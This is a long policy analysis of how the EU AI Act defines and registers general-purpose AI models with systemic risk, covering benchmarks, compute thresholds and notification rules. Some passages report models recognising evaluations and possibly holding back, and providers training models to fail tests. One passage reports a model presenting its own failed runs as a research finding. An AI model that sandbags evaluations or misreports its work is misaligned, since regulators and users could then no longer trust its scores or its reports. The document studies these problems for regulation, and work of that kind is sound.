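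The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o and acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary. Setting the cut-off is a policy decision about how many companies the rules should cover. The drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

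Providers could do the testing themselves, in stages, so that weak models skip the expensive tests. In the illustrative version, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. Other models go on to GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimums are 40% and 45%. Models that meet those minimums then take the expensive agent tests. If the regulator gets a substantially better score using the method the provider reported, the regulator's score counts.

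Some experts in the JRC's pool reject averaging benchmark scores. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a ten-point gain on one isn't equivalent to a ten-point gain on another. The paper's method tests whether a model is general-purpose, which is a lower threshold, but it would also work for a higher one. A language model follows a written rubric to rate each of more than 16,000 questions by how much of a given ability it demands. The tested model's ability is then the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Testers can replace the questions and keep the scale, which is an advantage when questions quickly stop being useful.

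The scale is weakest at its highest levels. Burden and colleagues want to define each level by the share of people who can do its tasks, with one person in 1,000 able to do a level-3 task and one in 100,000 able to do a level-5 task. Confirming level 5 directly would mean testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier tasks. A cut-off for the most advanced models would probably fall in that extrapolated range.

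### General ability, particular dangers or written descriptions

An index of general ability suits the Act's relative definition, but it is a poor measure of danger. The Joint Research Centre study *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* argues that a model can be some way behind the leaders in general ability and still be good at helping with a cyberattack. The biological model ESM3 is an extreme case. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* rests partly on peer-reviewed evidence that ESM3 is among the best models for protein design, an ability that none of the six benchmarks above measures.

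The safety-benchmark study therefore proposes two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would take cheap tests of general ability, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models would go on to tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattack and help with chemical or biological weapons, if they scored above a minimum, showed a warning sign, or were intended for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the minimum score.

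According to the study, cybersecurity testing is quite mature, while testing for manipulation and loss of control is at an early stage. A survey it cites found 144 sets of safety tests, but many are narrow, and many contain questions written by a language model, which can be unreliable. For loss of control, the study points to the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a model that matched the frontier today would have less than a third of the leading time horizon a year later.

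A test for a particular danger can have an absolute cut-off, such as whether the model can carry out a certain attack. More models will reach that cut-off each year, which is appropriate if the aim is to cover every model with that ability. The main objection is that testers can only test for dangers they have thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites unknown risks as its reason for not using evaluations as the main trigger of a pause in AI development.

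The leading developers define capability levels with written descriptions in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Tests inform this judgement but do not settle it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for the High level in biology and for the more dangerous "Critical" level, and further tests that are only informational.

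This design goes out of date most slowly because the description stays the same when the tests change, but it is also the hardest to enforce. Experts can read the same results and disagree about what counts as "meaningful help", and the developer's own staff currently make the first judgement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly argues that no major AI regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify it.

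| Design | What sets the cut-off | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | The score of a reference model | Cheap and easy to repeat | Poor guide to particular dangers; needs frequent updates |
| Tests of particular dangers | Success at a specific harmful task | Closest to the harm itself | Misses dangers that nobody has thought to test |
| Expert judgement | A written description of an ability | Tests can change while the rule stays the same | Hard to predict and to replicate |

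### How a fixed cut-off ages

The scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues published show how quickly a fixed cut-off goes out of date. If a regulator had set the cut-off at GPT-4o's score when OpenAI released the model in May 2024, it would soon have been outdated.

| Model | Released | Score | At or above 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 0.49 | No |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | −0.33 | No |
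| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 1.11 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, updated (Google) | September 2024 | 1.34 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 1.83 | Yes |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | January 2025 | 3.11 | Yes |

Nine of the 33 models were available by the end of May 2024, and only GPT-4o passed. (The data leave out a few strong models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, so the real number of passes may have been slightly higher.) By February 2025, nine models passed, and the cut-off covered a good part of the ordinary market instead of only the leader. GPT-4o was by then the weakest of the nine. The other eight had all come out since September, and they included two whose weights anyone could download and small, cheap models such as Gemini 1.5 Flash.

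The nine models came from only five companies, so a regulator could still have coped with them in early 2025. But the class was clearly growing, and by July 2025 Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference. Raising the cut-off to the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, would have reduced the class to two of the 33 models, o1-preview itself and o3-mini.

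They recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. This would keep the class small, but a company that starts designing a model today could not know what score would put that model in the class on release. A compute threshold is much more predictable.

The index and the compute threshold also select different models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B pass the GPT-4o cut-off, although both were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times that amount but falls below the cut-off, with a score of 0.52.

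A sharp cut-off causes problems for models that score close to it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it over the cut-off. That benchmark has only 198 questions, and if they are a sample of all similar questions, chance alone makes a score like Mistral's uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. A model's legal position should not depend on three or four questions, so a sensible rule would give each score a range and require further tests when the range includes the cut-off.

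Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how noise affects the ranking. Random errors of about 2.5 points in each score reversed the order of only 9 of the 528 pairs of models, and errors of about 5 points reversed 23. This is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but most of the pairs are easy to order because the models range from Llama 2, a weak model from 2023, to o3-mini. The check doesn't measure how often errors would move a model near the threshold across it.

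### When the best models reach the ceiling

A benchmark can only separate models while some of them still fail it. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, shows how short that period has become. Epoch AI produced it with more than 60 mathematicians in 2024, when the leading models solved under 2% of the problems. In July 2025 it added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 problems, each developed through several weeks of research. The best score at launch was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, although it had once written that some of the problems might remain beyond AI's abilities for decades.

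Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. That rule would have kept Tier 4 in the basket too long. Its own makers had declared it saturated, but the other recent scores that Sina reports, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, were too low for the rule to apply.

Tests of dangerous abilities saturate too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A perfect score is still enough for a trigger with an absolute cut-off, because it shows that the model has the ability tested, but the test can't show which of two models with perfect scores is more advanced.

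The usual response is to write a harder test, as Epoch AI has done. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and a computer checks each proof. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. The test can still measure large improvements, but a regulator could not have used it to distinguish between the four models that scored zero. A useful benchmark has to be hard enough to challenge the leading models and easy enough that the models just behind them can solve some of it. Recent evidence suggests that each benchmark meets both conditions for only about a year.

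Hard tests also contain more mistakes, because few people can check them. After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, Epoch AI had two AI models flag suspect problems and mathematicians review them. It corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable. Other benchmarks may have similar flaws. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Epoch AI verified one of eight newly reviewed benchmarks, found three flawed, and could not judge the other four because too little information had been published.

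### Leaked questions

If test questions appear in a model's training data, its score partly measures memory. One check is to compare the model's scores on questions the developer could and could not have seen. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, which is the opposite of the pattern leakage would produce. On the easier tiers, the model did better on the accessible problems, by 52% to 42%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results show no sign of leakage, although with so few problems only a large effect would be detectable.

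Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that providers can test themselves, but public questions are the most likely to leak into training data. They suggest adding hidden questions that the regulator controls. Tests could also use new questions each time. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, does this with batches of ten problems, and all the systems took the latest batch within four days in October 2026. Open problems such as those in FrontierMath Erdős have no published solutions to leak, but Adamczewski and Bloom do not consider contamination solved, because a proof may recombine results already in the literature.

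### How hard the testers try

The same model can get very different scores depending on its tools, its time limit and the number of attempts. In the data of Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 came fifth out of 33, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, came 31st because it repeatedly ran out of its text allowance before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. In a real classification, R1's low score would have exempted one of the strongest models of early 2025.

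Better tools and extra attempts also raise scores when nothing has gone wrong. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in one run and 17% in at least one of two runs. In the October test by First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system that coordinates many calls to the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Which result counts as the model's depends on how "the model" is defined.

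A fixed budget makes comparisons fair. Adamczewski and Bloom give every model $300 per problem and the same software. That is enough for a general index, which only has to rank models. For dangerous abilities, a modest budget could mislead, since a determined attacker can afford more than one attempt. Testers should therefore report a range, from a single cheap attempt to the best result they can get, and a cautious regulator would base the rule on the upper end.

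Providers may also prefer a low score, because it would free them from duties. They could train a model to fail the tests or put little effort into the testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues think that concern for their reputation limits this, because customers see the same benchmark results. This argument is plausible for general ability but weaker for dangerous abilities, since few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens. Their other safeguards are a ban on training on the test questions, statistical checks, whistleblower reports and repeat testing by the regulator.

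### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it has recognised the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were which. On their measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests.

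A model that recognises a test may not hold back, and the study did not measure whether it does. The finding still weakens any rule that treats a low score as proof of safety. Having outsiders repeat the tests helps against a provider that cheats, but not much against a model that holds back in every test, whoever runs it. It is more promising to build tests from real tasks and to compare results with the model's behaviour in actual use. High scores are easier to trust, since a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks.

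### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI publishes its own general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It has also tested whether the top models can do its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the text allowance set too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

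A second round of tests, published in November 2026, included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest index scores. A high index score can therefore identify the most advanced models without showing that they can do a professional's work.

Models also rank differently from field to field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Whether an open-weight model "matches" the most advanced ones also depends on the field, because the gap between open-weight and closed models varies. First Proof cites an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that the gap is roughly four months across general benchmarks, while Mantell and Stewart put it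 at six to seven months in cybersecurity. In research mathematics, First Proof's reviewers found the open-weight Kimi K3 generally less capable than the leading model of ten months earlier.

A model's score on an index can change without any change to the model. Lee reported an overall score of 164 for Fable 5.1, and by 23 October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported 166, presumably because Epoch AI had added new results and recalculated. That change is as large as the gap between first and second place in Lee's figures, so a law that used such an index would have to specify the version.

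Epoch AI tests models on real work, but its tasks come from one organisation and people have to grade them by hand. A model's failure to meet an employer's standard is also weak evidence that it is safe. A research institute rejects an article with one serious error, whereas someone attacking a computer network needs only one success in many attempts.

### Combining tests with compute

Capability tests come too late to be the only trigger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using them to recalibrate the compute threshold instead. If models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP start to pass a test that once required 10^25, the regulator has evidence for lowering the threshold. A rule could also use compute to decide which models need testing, then use the test results to decide which of those belong in the class. That would still miss dangerous models below the compute threshold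 unless someone else reported them. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that it could add other thresholds alongside the present one, which leaves room for such combinations.

How much testing to demand is still an open question. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) co-wrote a paper on this, which the JRC's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes as an attempt to get meaningful information about risks without an excessive burden. A $1,000 benchmark is a trivial expense for a company that spends tens of millions of euros on a training run, but the better tests take far more expert time. For First Proof, 30 reviewers needed two days to grade five systems on ten problems.

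## Defining capability in legal text

None of these tests is part of the AI Act. The Act describes the most capable models in words, which somebody then has to apply to a particular model. Under the main definition, in Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the text.

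### What the definition leaves open

Article 3 of the AI Act has 68 numbered definitions, but none for "capability". The closest is "performance", which means an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. This is little help with a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. The Act therefore leaves unclear whether a capability is what a model can do by itself or with tools attached. The broader reading seems more likely. The Act's criteria for designating a model include the tools it has access to, and the European Commission lists scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) as one way for a model below the state of the art to pose systemic risks.

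It is also unclear whether a model has to match the leaders in general or only in one field. The index that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measures general ability, though they leave open whether it would be a suitable legal tool for putting models in the systemic-risk class. The designation criteria point towards single fields, since they refer to separate state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality (type of input or output), such as biological sequences. If one field were enough, the class would grow considerably, because different models lead in different fields.

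Lawmakers could define capability by naming the abilities that count. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* does this for the Act's separate definition of a general-purpose model. It divides ability into four broad domains, including quantitative and logical reasoning, and combines the scores into a single measure of generality.

The Act doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced". Taken literally, the phrase excludes even a model slightly behind the best one, so the class would be almost empty. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the cut-off to fall between the weakest of the most advanced models and the strongest of the rest, but that requires first deciding which models are among the most advanced.

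The word "recorded" makes the standard depend on testing, because an ability that nobody has measured is not on record. The Act does not specify who has to measure an ability or under what conditions. The same model can have quite different records depending on the test set-up. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did better in First Proof's October test with an expensive set-up than with a cheap one. If the leader's record comes from the expensive set-up and a newcomer's from the cheap one, the newcomer will seem further behind than it is. Records are also incomplete at release. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

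Unreleased models probably don't set the standard, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer's strongest prototype is therefore arguably not a "general-purpose AI model" yet. This means the standard lags behind the best models in existence, so released models can meet it somewhat more easily.

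### A standard that moves with the leaders

In its guidelines, the European Commission says it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time. A model's legal position therefore depends partly on what other companies release. Suppose a model is among the leaders in January and can help a novice make a pathogen. If a dozen better models are on the market a year later, the model will rank lower but still be able to give the same help.

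Article 3(65) adds to the difficulty by defining systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Once ordinary models have the same ability, a provider could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most capable ones, a gap that Kutterer warned about.

One defence of the relative standard, that an old model adds little risk when better ones are available, holds only if the better ones are equally easy to misuse. A company can monitor a closed model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but nobody can recall an older model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

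In its questions and answers, the European Commission also defends a relative standard by arguing that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. Adaptation is plausible for software flaws, which developers can patch, but it is much slower in biology, where protection may require developing a vaccine. A relative standard is good for identifying new risks but is a weak basis for supervising known ones.

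Old models may not leave the class as easily as the definition implies. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no such review for a model that entered through the compute presumption and later fell behind. They compare such a model with the most advanced models "at the time of notification". The provider of an ageing model above 10^25 FLOP may therefore keep its duties. These involve some paperwork, but they also keep a possibly dangerous model under supervision.

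A provider whose model is below the compute threshold may be unable to tell on its own whether the model is in the class. Article 51(1)(a) includes a model if suitable technical tools and methods show that it has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission has not yet specified the tools, and the answer also depends on competitors' results. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used a third of the threshold compute but scored well above GPT-4o on Hobbhahn and colleagues' index. Under the wording of the Act, the provider of such a model might already have the extra duties, although under the guidelines it has no duty to notify.

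The risk of a fine in this situation is probably small. The Commission has told providers that only compute triggers notification for now, so it would be awkward to punish a provider for failing to guess a capability cut-off. The Commission would more likely designate the model, and the duties would then start only when it informs the provider.

### How the definition, the number and designation fit together

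Because the Act's definition of capability is open-ended, the Act adds a compute threshold and gives the Commission the power to designate models. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk, which covers most leading models without any argument about their abilities. Providers can rebut the presumption if it wrongly includes their model, and the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses.

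| Kind of model | Position at first | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP and among the leaders | In the class | Very little |
| Above 10^25 FLOP but well behind the leaders | In the class | The provider shows that its capabilities fall short |
| Below 10^25 FLOP but among the leaders | Unclear, with no duty to notify | The Commission designates it |
| Below 10^25 FLOP, of ordinary ability but very widely used | Outside the class | The Commission designates it for an equivalent impact |

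A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission considers benchmark results and how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case than the provider of one trained with 10^26. Safeguards, such as filters that stop misuse, are not grounds for rebuttal. This is reasonable because filters can fail, and one purpose of the extra duties is to make sure that they work.

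Removing a weak model from the class is more reliable than adding a strong one, because the weak model's provider has good reason to tell the Commission about it. The provider of a strong model outside the class has no such reason, so the Commission must find the model itself or rely on an alert from the scientific panel. Erben and colleagues suggest in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators check compute reports by looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The same search would also turn up candidates for designation.

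This difference is an argument for setting the compute threshold on the low side, since wrongly included models come to light by themselves. The drawback is that the AI Office must handle more notifications. The higher threshold that Erben and colleagues want would depend heavily on the Commission noticing the right models.

### The Annex XIII criteria

The Commission must consider seven criteria when it decides whether a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the full list from Annex XIII.

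| Criterion | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | A stand-in for capability | Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | A stand-in for capability | Size is easy to count, but quality has no agreed measure |
| (c) Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | A stand-in for capability | Cost and energy are only estimates of compute |
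| (d) Types of input and output | Mostly a stand-in for capability | Handling a type of data differs from handling it well |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Capability | Results depend on the tests and the testers |
| (f) Reach among business users | Impact | A popular model need not be a strong one |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Impact | The Act gives no figure |

Only criterion (e) measures capability directly. It covers the number of tasks a model can do without further training, how readily it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use, though these depend partly on how someone sets the model up. Criteria (a) to (c) overlap heavily because training compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data. The Commission should therefore treat a large model's high scores on all three as roughly one piece of evidence.

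Criterion (d) matters most for specialised models. Its mention of biological sequences fits the protein model ESM3, but such a model would still have to be general-purpose.

The Annex does not weight the criteria or require a model to meet all of them. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". This lets the Commission designate a small model with one alarming ability, but it also makes designations hard to predict, so a developer can't calculate a combination of size, scores and users that would keep its model out of the class.

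The only figure in the Annex concerns a model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The model then meets criterion (f) unless the provider disproves the presumption, but this does not by itself put the model in the class. If it did, many unremarkable models would be subject to the extra duties, since 10,000 business customers is not a large number for a popular service.

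In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue for taking reach seriously, mainly because of bias. A model that slants its political answers could gradually shift public opinion if millions of people consult it, even if it is far less capable than the most advanced models. They consider these harms less severe than those of dangerous capabilities but almost certain to be happening already. They base that confidence on how widely people use the models, not on a measured effect on opinion.

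Counting users is harder than the Annex suggests. A company that connects its own app to a model counts as one user, even if the app has a million users. When other firms host an open model, its developer doesn't know how many people use it. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that any firm serving more than a set number of users, however small the firm, report how many people use each model it offers every month. Both app makers and the companies that connect them to models would report, and the regulator would add up the figures. They rule out surveys because people know that they use ChatGPT but often not which model is behind it, and download counts because these are a poor measure of use. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports from firms that only host a model.

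The drafting also leaves a gap. Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for impact alone. But under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model is classified for its reach could therefore argue that the harms caused by that reach are not systemic risks and that it need not assess them. Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the Code of Practice singled out four types of risk, all from frontier capabilities. They thought most of the draft's commitments could still apply to bias, though red-teaming and protecting the model's weights would do little about it.

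### Changing the threshold by delegated act

The Act generally changes only through new legislation, but the European Commission (2025) lists the systemic-risk threshold among the exceptions. Under Article 51(3) in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary", so that the thresholds reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission has considerable room to decide when it arises.

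The article gives two examples of relevant developments. Algorithmic improvements let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The stated aim favours a threshold that tracks the leading models over one that tracks a fixed level of danger.

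The Commission could also use this power to add a capability trigger, such as a benchmark score that would oblige a provider to notify, as compute does now. The guidelines leave room for a delegated act to create new grounds for notification. A separate power, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, lets the Commission specify and update the designation criteria in Annex XIII, for example by defining a registered end-user.

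EU law limits both powers. The EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, so a delegated act can change only non-essential ones. It should be able to set a new compute figure or a list of benchmarks. Replacing the relative definition in Article 3(64) with an absolute standard of danger would almost certainly need an amending law, like the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A threshold based on a company's revenue probably would too, because revenue doesn't measure the state of the art. The Commission's quicker instruments can't make these changes, because the Code of Practice may not change the thresholds and the guidelines only set out the Commission's own reading of the law, which the EU's Court of Justice could reject.

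The procedure is also slow for this field. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by another three. Hobbhahn and colleagues want new benchmarks and cut-offs every six months, so a revision could be out of date by the time it took effect. A threshold that adjusts automatically would help, because the Commission would need only one delegated act to adopt the formula.

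The Commission has prepared to use its power to change the threshold, partly through the six expert studies. But neither the Commission nor the Omnibus had changed Article 51 by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief national governments that September on its plan to update the threshold, and that it preferred to keep the update separate from the wider simplification of digital rules. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

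Uuk, whose institute campaigned for rules on general-purpose models, presents the Act as a success for adaptive regulation. The Act can be adapted, but its threshold still dates from December 2023.

### Certainty against accuracy

Legal certainty is the principle that people should be able to work out their obligations before they act. It matters here because the fines are heavy and developers commit large sums to a training run before they know what the model can do. A definition is accurate if it covers the dangerous models and leaves out the others. A fixed compute figure gives a lot of certainty and moderate accuracy, which declines every year. A case-by-case judgement of danger could be more accurate, but a developer would learn the result only after building the model.

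Critics of the compute threshold mostly complain about accuracy. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that the threshold may not reliably reflect the level of risk and could lock in particular technologies and business models. Lock-in is plausible because a rule that counts training compute gives developers a reason to improve their models in other ways. However, a more technology-neutral test would be less predictable, and in 2023 the European AI Forum complained about uncertainty as well as compute.

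Among lawyers, Hacker objected that the figure was too high. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) finds that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine compute thresholds, and considers qualitative criteria and rules aimed at developers as alternatives. It also describes the Commission as under-resourced. That is a serious problem for qualitative criteria, because officials would have to examine every model individually.

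**A rolling list of leading models.** The Commission could publish a list of leading models with their scores and test conditions, and the rules could cover any new model that matches one of them. This would give "recorded" a definite meaning, and providers could run the same tests themselves. If the list changed while a model was being trained, the Commission could apply the version in force when training began. A provider's duties should not end automatically when its model drops off the list, because the provider would then stop reporting serious incidents while people were still using the model.

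Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* treats compute as a way to find models that deserve further scrutiny, which implies a later step such as testing. The Act already comes close to this, because a provider above the threshold can use test results to contest the presumption. But it has no published pass mark, which would let a model above 10^25 FLOP leave the class by scoring below a set level under set conditions.

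Bengio and other experts want a revised threshold with a rebuttal mechanism, according to Bertuzzi. Since the Act already has such a mechanism, they presumably want one that works better. This looks like the best of the options here because it keeps the early warning and corrects the most common error with little effort. Providers would have reason to aim for low scores, so the Commission would have to repeat some of the tests. The Commission would also still need to designate strong models that fall below the threshold.

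California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, combines compute with company size. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit and spares small companies, but it reflects a developer's ability to pay for compliance more than the danger of its models. A small company's model can be as capable as a large one's, and a rule based on size alone would cover the oil company Saudi Aramco regardless of how good its models are.

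A law with a numerical threshold can still be vague elsewhere. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, both address models that developers use internally but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Of the two, only New York's law requires the developers it covers to register. Its register identifies companies but not the models they use internally, whereas the EU's notification duty applies to each model.

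## Registering a model with the Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act sets out how a model enters the systemic-risk class and how its provider can contest the classification. The Act calls the procedure "notification" because the provider informs the Commission and does not ask for permission, though people often call it registration. The European Commission's *Article 52* page has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

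### When to notify and what to send

A provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the test for high-impact capabilities or the provider learns that it will. The provider usually learns this before the model meets the test, because the trigger is training compute, which companies plan in advance.

A provider may have to notify the European Commission before training has started. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking the model's compute for the rest of its life, because later training can take the total over the threshold.

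The notification can be short. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures (its example is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Two significant figures may overstate the precision of the estimate, which may be off by 30%. The guidelines do not mention test results, a release date or a safety plan at this stage. According to the guidelines, providers send the documents through EU SEND, a secure platform.

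The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, including versions made after release. A provider that turns one base model into a chatbot, a coding model and a slower "reasoning" model therefore notifies the Commission only once. According to the Commission's general FAQ, the duty to notify applies only to models that the provider intends to place on the EU market.

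### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 300 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 300 billion × 12 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company will train it on 16,384 H100 chips at 50% of their peak speed.

| Date | What happens | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2027 | The company approves the run and reserves the chips | It knows the model will pass the threshold, so the two weeks begin |
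| 22 February | | Last day to notify |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | None under Article 52 |
| 15 March | The total passes 10^25 FLOP | The extra duties start |
| 31 March | Pre-training ends at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | None under Article 52 |
| 1 July | The company releases the model in the EU | No approval needed |

The Commission hears about this model a week before training starts and more than four months before release. This is about the best case, because the example assumes three weeks' warning, the top of Erben and colleagues' one-to-three-week range. If the company had become sure only on 22 February, it would have had until 8 March, a week into training. With 100,000 chips, it would have passed the threshold by 3 March, before the deadline. The requirement to notify "without delay" should prevent most such late notifications, but the deadline depends on what the company knew and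 when, which outsiders can't easily establish.

The date can also come much later. Suppose the first estimate had been 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company had no reason to notify in February. On 10 May it decides to add a round of reinforcement learning that will take another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company has until 24 May to notify.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

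A provider can send arguments with its notification that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks. The European Commission asks for benchmark results as evidence that the model is not among the most advanced. If the model doesn't exist yet, the Commission asks for forecasts of those results, based for instance on the scores of smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and training techniques, and the tools the model will use.

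The provider has to supply the evidence and meet a high standard. Under the Act, its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and the Commission's guidelines add that they must be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. DLA Piper considers this difficult because a provider would have to show that various abilities have not emerged in the model and will not emerge later. That somewhat overstates the problem, because the comparison is with the leading models, and a provider whose model is clearly behind them on a good range of tests doesn't have to rule out every possible danger. The law firm is more convincing when it says that the criteria leave the Commission a lot of discretion, especially without a published pass mark.

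Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can see the file and respond. The final decision must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, and the extra duties continue while the provider waits. In the example above, if the Commission accepted the company's arguments on 20 April, the company would have had the duties from 15 March until then. If the Commission rejected the arguments, the duties would continue.

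Even after acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the information it gave was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

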